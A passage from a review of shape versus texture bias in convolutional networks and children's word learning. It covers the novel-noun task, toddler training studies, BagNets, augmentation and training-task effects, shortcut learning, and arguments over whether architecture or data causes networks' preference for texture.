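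Networks show less evidence of shape information in tests where local parts are less helpful. The probes that Lonnqvist and colleagues trained on broken contours were on average far less accurate than people, even with all the fragments present. In the visual anagrams, ResNet-50's last layers still grouped pictures by their pieces more than by the animal they formed. The claim that a network holds shape information but gives it little weight is therefore well supported for local contours but much less so for global shape, at least in ordinary CNNs trained on ImageNet. A more direct test would be to train probes on some pairs of anagrams and test them on others.

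### Predicting brain responses

CNN activations can predict brain responses, which was an early argument that these networks recognise objects by shape. In *Deep Neural Networks Are Predictive of Neural Data Through Textures*, Loke, Soerensen and colleagues (2024) attribute this ability to texture instead. They recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 57 people who viewed 200 photographs, versions that kept only texture statistics, and versions that kept only the object. They measured how much the responses to each pair of images differed, both in people and in five networks, and then used the differences in the networks to predict those in the brain.

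The texture versions contained no recognisable objects, but network features from them predicted people's brain responses to the original photographs almost as well as features from the originals did. Loke and colleagues conclude that the networks predict brain responses largely because they and the human visual system are both sensitive to texture. The texture versions also preserve simpler properties of the photographs, such as colour, which may explain some of the match.

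Jiang and colleagues found that arrangement may matter too. They used network activations to predict brain scans of eight people viewing photographs, then gave the networks blurred or bent versions of the same photographs. Both alterations worsened the predictions, more for CNNs than for vision transformers. However, the formula linking activations to brain responses came from unaltered photographs, so the predictions could have worsened simply because the altered images produced unfamiliar activations.

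CNNs with more human-like texture statistics are not necessarily better models of the brain. De Paolis and colleagues tested whether 12 CNNs whose texture statistics better matched human texture categories also had a higher Brain-Score, a set of tests of how well a model predicts primate brain activity and behaviour. They found no correlation, although 12 networks are too few to rule out a modest one.

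## The shape bias in children's word learning as a test for networks

The term "shape bias" originally described how young children learn the names of objects. A child who hears the word "cup" for the first time has to guess whether it refers to the object's shape, its colour, its material or something else. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine illustrated the problem in 1960 with a linguist who hears someone say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word could mean "rabbit", "animal" or "white thing", and one example isn't enough to tell which. Children learn words quickly anyway, partly because they expect objects with the same name to have the same shape.

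Geirhos and colleagues later used the term "shape bias" for a network's choice between shape and texture when it names a familiar class. This test differs enough from the word-learning test that a network can prefer shape in one and not in the other.

### A new word for a new object

Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones introduced the novel-noun task in 1988 with two-year-olds, three-year-olds and adults. Scientific American's *For Word Learning, Size Matters If You're A Dog* describes a session with a three-year-old. The experimenter put a blue, U-shaped wooden toy about two inches across on the table and called it "a dax". Of the seven other toys that followed, some had the same shape but were larger or smaller, some were cloth or sponge instead of wood, and some had the same size and texture but a different shape. The experimenter either held up one toy and asked whether it was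 a dax, or held up two and asked which one was.

By about age two, children systematically extended an object's name to toys of the same shape. This tendency was stronger in older children and strongest in adults.

The task is an easy test of shape perception. In the standard version, as *Changes in Visual Object Recognition Precede the Shape Bias* explains, one test object has exactly the same simple shape as the named object and the others share none of its parts. A child has to know that shape probably matters more to the name than colour, size or texture, but doesn't have to work out how the parts fit together. Choosing by shape is therefore weak evidence that a child or network is sensitive to global shape.

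### Two explanations

One explanation is that children learn the shape bias from the words they already know. Smith, Jones and colleagues (2002) describe four steps in *Object Name Learning Provides On-the-Job Training for Attention*. A child first learns names for particular objects, such as one ball and one cup. The child then learns what each category has in common, for example that balls are round. Most early nouns name categories of similarly shaped things, so the child next learns a more general rule, that objects with the same name usually have the same shape. Finally, this rule leads the child to attend to shape when hearing a new name, which makes further names easier to learn.

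The other explanation is that children assume a noun names a *kind* of thing and use shape to judge which kind an object belongs to. If so, they should give shape less weight when they have better evidence. Some experiments fit this prediction. Susan Gelman and Paul Bloom found that young children consider how an object was created when naming it, and Deborah Kemler Nelson and colleagues found that two-year-olds name artefacts by their function.

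The evidence on vocabulary is mixed. If children learn the bias from words, those who know more words should generally show it more strongly. Several studies found that vocabulary size predicts the bias better than age does. However, Graham and Poulin-Dubois tested 73 infants with shape against colour in *Infants' reliance on shape to generalize novel labels* and found that reliance on shape did not vary with vocabulary size. The two explanations are compatible, since a child could learn from words that shape is a good sign of what kind of thing an object is.

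### Teaching toddlers the bias

Smith and colleagues tested the vocabulary explanation by teaching new words to 17-month-olds, who are too young to extend names systematically by shape. Eight children learned the names "wif", "zup", "dax" and "lug" in weekly play sessions over seven weeks. Each name belonged to two objects that had the same shape but differed in colour, texture and size. Another eight children received no training.

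In the first test, the experimenter held up one of the training objects, named it and asked the child to find another. The child chose among three unfamiliar objects, one matching the first only in shape, one only in colour and one only in texture. In the second test, the named object and its name were new as well.

A second experiment had three groups of eight children. One group repeated the original training in six sessions. Another played with the same objects without hearing names for them. The third learned two names for categories based on colour and two for categories based on texture. The table shows how often children in the first test chose by the property that had defined the training categories, and how often they chose by shape in the second test. Guessing would give 33%.

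| | Training objects | New objects with new names |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, named shape categories | 88% | 70% |
| Experiment 1, no training | 36% (shape) | 34% |
| Experiment 2, named shape categories | 66% | 65% |
| Experiment 2, shape categories without names | 62% | 32% |
| Experiment 2, named colour and texture categories | 67% | 34% |

The children who heard no names during play still learned that the training objects belonged together by shape, but they did not apply this to new objects. Learning the more general rule apparently required both names and categories consistently based on shape.

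The training also seems to have affected language outside the laboratory. In the first experiment, the trained children gained an average of 41.4 object names in eight weeks, compared with 13.8 for the untrained children. The two groups' gains in other kinds of words did not differ. Parents might have practised naming at home after watching the sessions, but the second experiment makes this explanation less likely. In that experiment, some children learned colour and texture categories, and their parents watched much the same naming games. These children's vocabularies still grew more slowly than those of the children who learned named shape categories.

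These effects are large, but the groups were very small and parents supplied the vocabulary counts. The experiment shows that a few well-chosen words can produce a shape bias, but not that ordinary vocabulary, whose categories are less tidy, is the usual cause.

### How reliable the effect is

By current standards, the earliest studies had small samples and weak statistical tests. Kucker, Samuelson and colleagues, in *Reproducibility and a Unifying Explanation* (2019), acknowledge this but conclude from three decades of research that the effect is robust. They also show that its size depends on details of the experiment:

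- When objects are deformable, children extend a name mostly by shape if they have to choose between two objects. If they judge one object at a time, they also accept objects of the same material.
- Sixteen-month-olds are more likely to choose by material in a highchair, where they usually meet foods such as applesauce, than at an ordinary table.
- When an object has features that suggest an animal, such as eyes, English-speaking three-year-olds require a match in texture as well as shape.
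- Some children who are late to talk prefer texture.

Kucker and colleagues interpret this variation as evidence that children learn the bias from regularities in language and in their surroundings. Smith and Larissa Samuelson, who helped develop the vocabulary explanation, co-wrote the review. A defender of the other explanation could interpret some of the same findings differently. For example, eyes are good evidence that an object is an animal, a kind for which surface matters.

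Children also differ widely in their shape bias. *Investigating the shape bias in typically developing children and children with autism* reports that typically developing children favoured shape over colour from 20 months. The autistic children did not show this bias as a group, even at 54 months, although some did individually.

How children recognise familiar objects also changes with age. Kucker and colleagues report that children around their first birthday rely heavily on distinctive parts, such as a duck's bill or a car's wheels, and learn to use overall three-dimensional shape closer to two. This early strategy resembles many CNNs' reliance on local shape.

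### Shape against colour in trained networks

In *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017) adapted the novel-noun task for Inception, a CNN trained on ImageNet. Each trial used three pictures. In one trial, the first picture showed a silver tuning fork, and the two possible matches were a black tuning fork with the same shape and a silver guitar capo (a clamp for the strings) with the same colour.

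The network did not need a word for any of these objects. Ritter and colleagues recorded its last-layer features $h$ for each picture and measured the distance $d$ between them. They counted a choice for shape if

$$d\bigl(h(\text{silver fork}),h(\text{black fork})\bigr)<d\bigl(h(\text{silver fork}),h(\text{silver capo})\bigr).$$

The shape bias is the share of trials with a choice for shape. Every trial counts, and a network that guessed would score 50%.

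Inception scored 68% on 50 sets of pictures based on objects from child experiments, and 97% on 30 sets that Ritter and colleagues collected from the web. The scores probably differ because the first collection has varied backgrounds and the second has plain white ones.

Ritter and colleagues also trained the same design 15 times from different random starting weights. On the first collection, the average shape bias rose from 45% at the start of training to 63% at the end. The trained networks' shape biases had a standard deviation of about 5 points, even though their ImageNet accuracies were almost identical.

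The early rise in shape bias resembles children's development. Ritter and colleagues proposed a memory-based network built on Inception as a model of how people learn words from single examples. But ImageNet, with its 1,000 categories, is a poor substitute for the experience of a child, who typically develops the bias before knowing more than 50 to 100 object words.

### Why a preference over colour is not a preference over texture

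The tuning forks show why these results do not conflict with the texture bias that Geirhos and colleagues reported a year later. Suppose all three objects have the same smooth metal surface, and a made-up network gives 3 points for a match in texture, 2 for shape and 1 for colour. The black fork matches the silver fork in texture and shape, for 5 points, while the capo matches it in texture and colour, for 4. The network therefore extends the new name by shape. If the same network is given a greyscale version of the elephant-skinned cat, "elephant" gets 3 points for texture and "cat" gets 2 for shape, so the network classifies the image as an elephant.

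The reverse is also possible. A network that gives 3 points for colour, 2 for shape and 1 for texture would choose the capo over the black fork, by 4 points to 3, but would classify the greyscale picture as a cat, by 2 points to 1.

Even if both tests compared shape with texture, they could give different results, because extending a new name depends on how similar two pictures are in the network's features, whereas naming a known class depends on the weights the classification layer has learned for those features. Suppose a layer has three units for shape and two for texture. Pictures with the same shape then share three active units and pictures with the same texture share two, so the network extends a new name by shape. But if the classification layer gives each texture unit twice the weight of a shape unit, the elephant-skinned cat gets 4 points for "elephant" and 3 for "cat".

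### Negative images

Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Shape Bias Property of Convolutional Neural Networks*, dispute that CNNs have a shape bias by nature. They tested small CNNs on negative images, with light and dark reversed. A negative changes an object's colours but keeps its shape, and people usually recognise the object easily.

They trained the same design in three ways, on handwritten digits and on small colour photographs from ten classes. One network saw only ordinary images. Another also saw negatives with the correct labels. For the third, they moved the label of every negative on by one, so that a negative 3 counted as a 4. The table gives the accuracy of each network, judged by the correct labels:

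| Training images | Ordinary digits | Negative digits | Ordinary photographs | Negative photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary only | 99.5% | 28.3% | 79.7% | 38.7% |
| With negatives, correct labels | 99.5% | 99.5% | 78.3% | 78.5% |
| With negatives, shifted labels | 99.5% | 0% | 75.4% | 4.2% |

All three networks classified ordinary digits equally well, but they handled negatives very differently. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that a CNN does not need a shape bias to be accurate on ordinary images. This is convincing as a claim about the architecture, and the third network shows that a CNN can learn to let brightness override shape. But its training labels required this, while the ImageNet labels used for Ritter and colleagues' networks did not. The two results are compatible if the shape preference comes from training.

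The first network's low scores are harder to interpret. A negative image has unfamiliar colours, but they do not suggest another class the way elephant skin suggests "elephant". The test therefore measures how well the network recognises objects when their colours change, not which of two conflicting cues it follows. A negative also keeps the spatial pattern of fur or stripes, so the test does not separate shape from texture.

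In a further experiment, Hosseini and colleagues trained CNNs on ordinary digits from all ten classes and negatives from only nine, then tested them on negatives from the remaining class. Average accuracy was 97.7% for networks with normalisation layers and 0% for those without. The networks with these layers applied what they had learned about negatives to a class they had not seen in negative, much as the toddlers applied a rule about shape to new names.

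### Learning the bias from a few examples

Feinman and Lake (2018), in *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks*, recreated the toddler experiment more closely. In their first version, each object was a list of 60 zeros and ones, with 20 each for shape, colour and texture. They trained a small network without convolutions to name objects by shape, then gave it the equivalent of the second toddler test, in which the shapes, colours and textures were all new.

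Before training, the network chose the object of the same shape in 35% of trials, close to the 33% expected from guessing. After training on three examples of each of four categories, it did so in 80%. The toddlers had reached 70% with two examples of each of four categories.

The second version used pictures of coloured polygons and a small CNN, which needed more data and reached 75% with six examples of each of eight categories. When Feinman and Lake named the objects by colour instead, the CNN developed a colour bias from only three examples of each of two categories. They point out that a single pixel can identify a colour, whereas recognising a shape requires combining many pixels.

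These results strongly support the claim that a simple learner can acquire a general preference from how names are organised, without built-in knowledge of kinds, but they do not establish that children acquire it this way. The pictures also made texture unusually easy to separate from shape, because Feinman and Lake stored texture in an extra image channel alongside red, green and blue. They did this because an untrained network already preferred shape when the texture covered the object in the ordinary colour channels.

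Feinman and Lake also asked whether networks, like children, learn names faster as their preference for shape grows. They trained 20 CNNs to name shapes, colours and textures together, with the three kinds of words in roughly the proportions of a child's early vocabulary. Across the networks, larger gains in shape choices went with larger gains in shape-based names, with a correlation of 0.76, compared with 0.81 in a study of eight children. Such a correlation doesn't show that the bias speeds up naming, since learning more shape categories could strengthen the bias.

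The mix of training words also matters for other kinds of network. *Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents* (2017) describes an agent that learned words in a simulated environment. The agent developed a marked shape bias only when it was trained exclusively on shape words (20 in all).

*Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (2026) reports that small language models, with 3.4 to 25.6 million parameters and trained on synthetic data, did not form a general rule about how nouns relate to features. They learned to match sentence patterns with features instead, and their accuracy on new nouns stayed at chance, between 50% and 52%. The models processed no images, so the result limits what such training on word sequences alone can explain but does not bear directly on image classifiers.

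### A child-style test with shape against texture

None of these network experiments compared shape with texture in photograph-like images. Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022) made that comparison in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*. They used sets of three pictures, in which one picture had the same shape as the first and the other had the same texture. They took the network's choice to be whichever of these two was closer to the first in its second-to-last layer.

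Tartaglini and colleagues began with the conflict images of Geirhos and colleagues, in which the texture covers the background as well as the object. In child experiments, the texture stays within the object. They faded the background to white in six steps. With the original background, an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 chose shape in only 2% of trials, a stronger texture bias than in the usual naming test, where its shape bias is roughly 20%. With a white background, it chose shape slightly more often than texture.

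The other trained networks preferred shape more strongly when the background was white. Two vision transformers and SAYCam-S reached a shape bias of between 70% and 80%. SAYCam-S is a CNN trained without labels on video from a camera that one child wore at intervals between the ages of 6 and 32 months. A ResNet-50 trained without labels using DINO reached nearly 100%. Tartaglini and colleagues saw much the same pattern when they repeated the experiment using class names for the networks that had learned from labels.

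However, a ResNet-50 with random weights also had a strong shape bias on a white background, so these scores did not measure only learned shape preference. The two pictures with the same shape had identical outlines in the same position, so even random filters could respond similarly to both. In a second experiment, Tartaglini and colleagues moved the objects to random positions and varied their size. All the networks still chose shape more often than texture, but their scores varied more.

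The third experiment most closely resembled the task given to children. It combined 16 simple unfamiliar shapes with 16 textures, which gave 256 objects and 57,600 sets of three. Shape bias was generally lower than with the familiar objects. Most networks chose shape less often as the objects grew larger, and some preferred texture at the largest sizes, perhaps because a larger object displays more of its texture. When the objects were in random positions, the untrained ResNet-50 chose shape at close to the chance rate, and the ImageNet-trained version chose it more often. This is better evidence that training on ImageNet increases a preference for shape.

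Tartaglini and colleagues summarise their results as showing that networks prefer shape when tested under conditions closer to those used with children. This summary fits the first two experiments with white backgrounds better than the third, in which the preference depended on the network and the object's size. Children's choices can also depend on the materials. In *Relation between dimensional distinctiveness and comparison format*, Lagarrigue and Thibaut (2025) tested 300 preschoolers with materials that set shape against flat surface texture. Seeing several examples of a new name can lead children to rely on a less conspicuous property, but the size of this effect depended on how easily they could tell the shapes and textures apart.

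SAYCam-S learned from a child's surroundings but received no names, which the toddler experiment suggests are important. It still preferred shape on white backgrounds, so a network can prefer shape without learning any words. Its preference may differ from the children's, because the toddlers who played without hearing names did not prefer shape when they met new objects.

More recent studies give similar tasks to vision-language models, which take both images and text. *The in-context inductive biases of vision-language models differ across modalities* (2025) reports that these models generalise differently from image examples in a prompt than from text examples.

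### Children and the conflict images

Children have also taken the test designed for networks. In *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness* (2023), Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann showed conflict images to 52 children and adolescents aged 4 to 15, and to three adults. The full set had 240 conflict images and 160 ordinary photographs, and participants could stop after any block of 20. Each picture appeared for 300 milliseconds, followed by a noise mask. Participants then pointed to one of 16 icons on a printed sheet, with no time limit. The researchers made the task a game in which the child trained a character such as a spy or a safari guide.

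Like adults in this test, the children relied heavily on shape and not on texture, so the preference probably doesn't depend on decades of experience with pictures. The result doesn't show how the preference begins, because even the youngest participants were about two years past the age when children start to extend new names by shape.

The test also shares some weaknesses with the adult version. The conflict images came from the same set, in which people find the textures hard to recognise, and the answer sheet again showed icons instead of words. The youngest children also had trouble with some categories. In related experiments with undistorted greyscale photographs, four- to six-year-olds recognised 36% of the clocks, compared with 97% for adults.

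Huber and colleagues did not give the same children a novel-noun task. Giving one group both tasks would show whether the children who most consistently extend the word "dax" by shape are also the ones who most often identify a cat-shaped image with elephant-skin texture as a cat.

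## Where the preference for texture comes from

Researchers have looked for the cause of networks' preference for texture in ImageNet's photographs, in how training programs crop and recolour them, in the task the network has to solve, and in the architecture. The preference may depend on what a network learns from, as it can in children. A few weeks of naming games gave 17-month-olds a preference for shape.

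### Small patches are nearly enough for ImageNet

A network has little reason to learn an object's global shape if small pieces of a photograph already identify the class. Brendel and Bethge built their BagNets to find out how far small pieces go. They replaced most of ResNet-50's 3 × 3 filters with 1 × 1 filters, which do not widen the receptive field, so that each unit in the last convolutional layer depends on a square of only 9, 17 or 33 pixels. The network turns each square $p$ into a list of 2,048 features $h(p)$, and a linear classifier with weights $w_c$ scores it for every class $c$. The score for the whole image is the average over all $n$ squares:

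$$s_c=\frac1n\sum_{p}w_c\cdot h(p).$$

A BagNet averages the evidence from all the squares, so its output does not depend on where they are. A picture of five loose wheels can therefore score higher for "bicycle" than a photograph of a bicycle.

Geirhos and colleagues report these top-5 accuracies on ImageNet:

| | Largest visible square | Share of the image | Top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | 9 × 9 pixels | 0.2% | 70.0% |
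| BagNet-17 | 17 × 17 pixels | 0.6% | 80.3% |
| BagNet-33 | 33 × 33 pixels | 2.2% | 86.4% |
| ResNet-50 | whole image | 100% | 92.9% |

The figures in Brendel and Bethge's own paper are slightly higher, at 80.5% and 87.6% for the two larger squares. BagNet-17 is about as accurate as AlexNet, which can use the whole image.

The squares that most influence a BagNet's classification are often not textures. BagNets recognise flamingos by their beaks and book jackets by their lettering. They often identify the tench, a large fish, by fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up for the camera. A beak is a local shape, and the fingers are not part of the fish. The BagNet results therefore show that ImageNet rarely requires global shape, but not that texture alone is enough.

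Brendel and Bethge also tested whether ordinary networks add up local evidence in the same way. They blanked out many separate squares in an image, first one at a time and then all at once. In a BagNet, the combined effect on a class's score is the sum of the separate effects. This was nearly true of VGG-16 for squares more than 30 pixels apart, but less so for deeper and more accurate networks, which evidently combine information over longer distances.

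ImageNet's narrow classes may also reward attention to surfaces. Hermann and colleagues point to the many dog breeds, which often have similar shapes and differ in their coats. Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026), in *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, provide some evidence for this. They compared two versions of ResNeXt-50, a relative of ResNet-50, after training both on ImageNet. One version had dilated filters, which leave gaps between the pixels they sample and so cover a wider area. Sawada and colleagues then trained only a new last layer for each of several small datasets:

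| | Ordinary filters | Dilated filters |
|---|---|---|
| Sketches | 54.5% | 57.6% |
| Silhouettes | 92.9% | 95.0% |
| Textures | 46.6% | 46.8% |
| Dog breeds | 71.5% | 45.0% |

The wider filters made the network slightly better at recognizing sketches and silhouettes but much worse at recognizing dog breeds. They made no difference on a dataset consisting only of textures, so on dogs the network may have lost fine detail other than texture, such as the shape of the muzzle.

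### Learning shape when the labels require it

If ImageNet causes the preference for texture, a CNN should readily learn shape from other images. Hermann and colleagues trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 from scratch on three datasets, once with labels for shape and once with labels for texture. They used between 5% and 100% of the training images and tracked accuracy over 90 passes through the data.

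One dataset contained the usual conflict images, and another contained Navon figures, which are large letters composed of small ones. The third came from ImageNet-C, a benchmark of photographs corrupted with synthetic noise, blur, weather or digital distortions. In this dataset, the object's class served as the shape and the type of corruption, such as fog, served as the texture.

Overall, the networks learned shape at least as easily as texture. The Navon figures give the fairest comparison, because the large and small letters have the same 26 forms and either could be classified without error. Both networks learned the large letters at least as accurately as the small ones, and AlexNet did so with fewer images and fewer passes. The conflict images are less balanced, because each category had nine photographs for training but only two texture images.

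The result shows that CNNs can learn to classify these shapes without unusual difficulty. It does not show which cue a CNN will rely on when shape and texture both predict the label, as they do in most photographs, because only one of them predicted it in each run.

### Why random crops favour texture

Each time a photograph is used in training, the standard procedure cuts out a random rectangle covering between 8% and 100% of its area and resizes it to 224 × 224 pixels. Because every area in that range is equally likely, nearly half of the crops cover less than half of the photograph. Such a crop may contain only a cat's flank, yet its label is still "cat". Texture is the more dependable cue because almost every crop of a cat shows fur, but only some include the complete outline.

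Hermann and colleagues tested this explanation by training networks on a fixed crop from the centre instead:

| | Shape bias, centre crops | Shape bias, random crops | ImageNet accuracy, centre crops | ImageNet accuracy, random crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 37.5% | 28.2% | 50.7% | 56.4% |
| VGG-16 | 15.8% | 11.2% | 62.5% | 71.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 28.4% | 19.5% | 70.7% | 76.6% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 27.9% | 23.1% | 77.3% | 80.3% |

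Random crops lowered the shape bias of all four networks, but the networks trained on centre crops were still clearly texture-biased. Random cropping therefore strengthens the preference for texture but is not its only source.

### Colour, blur and noise

Other alterations work in the opposite direction. Hermann and colleagues added them one after another to the training of a ResNet-50, each time keeping the earlier ones:

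| Training | Shape bias | Shape match | Texture match | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random crops | 19.5% | 11.7% | 48.4% | 76.6% |
| + colour distortion | 25.8% | 15.3% | 44.2% | 76.9% |
| + blur | 30.7% | 17.2% | 38.8% | 76.8% |
| + noise | 36.1% | 20.1% | 35.5% | 75.9% |
| + crops of at least 64% of the image | 48.7% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 73.5% |
| + alterations applied more often | 55.2% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 72.0% |
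| + 270 passes instead of 90 | 62.2% | 38.3% | 23.3% | 71.1% |

Each alteration probably makes some property of a surface less useful for predicting the class:

- Colour distortion changes the colours at random and sometimes removes them altogether, so a network can no longer count on elephants being grey. This also matters in the conflict test, whose textures carry colour.
- Blur averages neighbouring pixels. It erases individual hairs long before it erases the outline of the animal.
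- Noise changes every pixel independently. A fine pattern is easily lost in it, while a long contour survives because many pixels along it still agree.
- Larger crops leave more of the outline in the picture.

Rotating the photographs by multiples of 90 degrees leaves both fur and outline intact, so it should have no such effect. On its own, rotation left shape bias at 19.4%.

The final network recognised more shapes. Its shape match more than tripled, while the share of answers that matched neither cue stayed close to 40%. The ResNet-50 trained on rotation prediction showed hardly any such improvement.

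As shape bias rose, ImageNet accuracy fell by 5.5 points, mostly in the later steps. Colour distortion and blur together raised shape bias by 11 points without lowering accuracy. The largest single drop, 2.4 points, came with the larger crops. Some of that drop may be unrelated to texture, because small random crops also give the network more varied pictures and so make it harder to memorise the training set.

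Blur and colour perception also change as a child's eyesight matures. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) trained networks on images that imitate this development from birth to age 25. The images start out blurred, with little colour and only the strongest contrasts, and gradually become normal. In one version of the experiment, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 34% to 85%.

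Lu and colleagues then simulated the three aspects separately. Blur alone raised shape bias only to 41%, and blur and colour together to 44%, but contrast alone raised it to 73%. Their contrast filter removes the components of an image that fall below a threshold. It removes texture first because weak contrasts mostly trace an object's surface, while strong ones mostly trace its overall structure. Each figure comes from one trained network, so small differences, such as 41% versus 44%, mean little.

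Lu and colleagues also presented the same stages in random order, and the network chose shape less often than it did with the natural order, particularly in the middle and later parts of training.

### The training task

Supervised training on ImageNet rewards the use of any feature that separates the 1,000 classes. If the class labels cause the texture bias, a network that learns from the same photographs without labels should show less of it. Hermann and colleagues compared supervised training with four training tasks that use no labels.

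Rotation prediction has already appeared above. In exemplar learning, the network receives several altered copies of each photograph and has to give them similar features, while keeping them apart from the features of other photographs. SimCLR follows a similar principle but alters the pictures more heavily, with crops, colour distortion and blur. BigBiGAN trains one network to generate pictures from lists of numbers and another to recover the numbers from a picture. The results for ResNet-50, again with new classification layers trained on ImageNet labels, were:

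| Training | Shape bias | Shape match | Texture match | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 21.9% | 13.5% | 48.2% | 75.8% |
| Exemplar | 14.4% | 7.5% | 44.7% | 41.8% |
| BigBiGAN | 31.9% | 17.7% | 37.7% | 55.4% |
| Rotation prediction | 32.3% | 14.2% | 29.8% | 44.4% |
| SimCLR | 37.0% | 17.3% | 29.4% | 69.2% |
| Supervised, with SimCLR's alterations | 40.4% | 23.1% | 34.0% | 76.3% |

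The training task clearly makes some difference. Hermann and colleagues suggest that rotation prediction discourages the use of textures that look the same at any orientation, since these can't reveal how far a picture has been turned. Exemplar learning may encourage the use of texture, because two small crops of one photograph may show different parts of a cat, and what they share is often the fur.

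The absence of labels explains little of SimCLR's higher shape bias, which was 37.0% against 21.9% for the supervised network. A supervised network trained with SimCLR's alterations reached 40.4%, as the last row of the table shows. This comparison does not completely isolate the effect of the alterations, because the network also followed SimCLR's much longer training schedule, and longer training raised shape bias by seven points in the augmentation experiment.

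Hermann and colleagues' nearest-neighbour test, which needs no ImageNet labels, showed the same texture bias in the convolutional features themselves, so the retrained classification layers were not its only source. For the ResNet-50 trained on rotations, the result matched the texture in 42.7% of cases and the shape in 3.3%. For exemplar learning, the figures were 40.8% and 0.3%. These networks' features grouped the images by texture without being trained on ImageNet's fine-grained labels, such as dog breeds, so those labels cannot be the whole explanation.

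### Features that are easy to learn

A network may also prefer texture because texture is easier to extract than shape. This would be a case of shortcut learning, which *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) defines as using a rule that works on the training data but is unstable when the data change. For example, identifying cats by their fur works well on ImageNet photographs but fails on a picture of a cat with elephant skin.

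*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an extreme example, a 2020 experiment by Harshay Shah and colleagues. Each image joined a handwritten digit to a small photograph. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck, so either half was enough to tell the two classes apart. The networks used only the digit. Replacing the photograph with one from the other class did not change their answers. Larger networks and adversarially trained ones did not use the photograph either.

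Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separate two reasons why a network might use a feature. Predictivity is how reliably the feature indicates the label. Availability is how easily the network can extract it, which depends partly on how much of the image it covers. They tested the effect of size with pictures of a coloured circle and a coloured square, in which each object's colour predicted the class. When both were equally reliable, a ResNet-18 relied more on the larger object. When the difference in size was large enough, it relied on the larger object more than an ideal classifier would, even if that object was less reliable.

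They also derived a rule for a simple case. Suppose there are two classes, and feature $i$ has an average value of $+\mu_i$ in one and $-\mu_i$ in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The sign of the feature then indicates the correct class with probability

$$\rho_i=\tfrac12\left(1+\operatorname{erf}\frac{\mu_i}{\sqrt2}\right).$$

The feature is multiplied by a factor $a_i$, its availability, before it reaches the network. This factor affects a purely linear network only as far as the statistics justify. A very wide network with one hidden layer of ReLU units is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product $a_i\mu_i$.

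If $\mu_1=1$ and $\mu_2=2$, the first feature is right 84% of the time and the second 98%. But if the first is three times as available, the products are 3 × 1 = 3 and 1 × 2 = 2, and the network is more sensitive to the less accurate feature. The derivation uses several approximations and gives only the direction of the preference, not its size. In experiments with small networks, the preference for the more available feature grew with the number of layers.

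This account fits several facts about texture. In the conflict images, the texture covers the whole picture, and removing it from the background makes networks answer by shape more often. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith also found that an Inception-ResNet v2's texture match peaked very early in training on ImageNet and then declined, as expected if the network learns texture first.

Availability explains the texture bias only if there is evidence, independent of the bias itself, that texture is more available than shape, and that evidence varies with the images. In Hermann and Lampinen's artificial images, shape was easier than texture to decode from an untrained network, and training favoured shape. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reports that, on tasks that depend on texture, networks often learned from a few coarse patterns in the image and neglected fine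 detail that predicted the label better. A general preference for easy features therefore leads to a preference for fine texture only when the images make fine texture easy to use.

### Kayyam's case for architecture

Kayyam argues that convolution itself causes the preference for texture. A filter covers only a few pixels, which gives local patterns priority over long-range structure. Pooling lets a network recognise a cat anywhere in the picture, but it discards exact positions and therefore the spatial relationships that define a global shape. On this view, training on altered images can teach a network to ignore particular textures but does not change the mechanism, so the preference for texture returns when the images change, and more data will not help. Kayyam calls instead for architectures that represent the relations between parts explicitly or send signals backwards as well as forwards.

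The supporting experiment uses simple pictures, 28 pixels wide, of objects that vary in size and position. Every square is striped and every circle is dotted, so a network can solve the task perfectly from shape or texture alone. Kayyam trained each network from scratch on 5,000 of these pictures for ten passes, without augmentation, and averaged the results of ten runs. The networks were tested on ordinary pictures, pictures with the textures swapped, texture without shape, and shape without texture.

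All the networks were almost perfect on the ordinary pictures. When the textures were swapped, accuracy measured by shape fell sharply because the networks classified by texture. They also did better with texture alone than with shape alone, so the conflict test and cue suppression give the same result in these pictures. The texture was confined to the object, so a textured background cannot explain the preference.

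Kayyam also changed a CNN's architecture to allow only some of its units to be active. With the same data and training, this CNN relied less on texture and did much better on the swapped pictures. The improvement did not carry over to textured versions of two standard datasets, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing. Kayyam presents the result only as proof that changing the architecture can shift the preference.

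### How well the case holds up

The toy experiment does not establish that convolution causes the CNNs' preference for texture. A small square and a small circle differ mainly at the corners, while stripes and dots differ all over the surface, so a learner of any architecture that uses the more available feature would choose texture. One of the comparison networks was a multilayer perceptron, which has no filters or pooling and no built-in assumption that neighbouring pixels are related. Kayyam reports better results for texture alone than for shape alone across the networks. If that includes the perceptron, convolution is not necessary for the effect.

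By contrast, Hermann and Lampinen's networks favoured shape when both cues predicted the label. Hermann and Lampinen used larger pictures, with more shapes and textures, than the other experiment did. They also measured the preference with probes rather than a conflict test, so the two results do not directly contradict each other. Still, the same kind of architecture seems to favour different cues in different pictures.

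The evidence from retraining is stronger. ResNet-50's shape bias rises from 22% to 81% when Geirhos and colleagues train it on Stylized-ImageNet, and to 62% with the ordinary alterations in the table above. Its filters, layers and pooling are the same in every case. Together with the experiments on learning shape directly, this shows that architecture alone cannot explain the answers CNNs give in the conflict test.

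Kayyam would reply that such training changes behaviour but not the underlying mechanism. Some evidence supports this. Stylised training improved ResNet-50's score on the visual anagrams only modestly, so a network can answer by shape in the conflict test and still make little use of global shape. Geirhos and colleagues also found that a network trained on stylised and ordinary images returned to a shape bias of 20.5% after further training on ordinary photographs alone. But the data explanation also predicts this return to texture.

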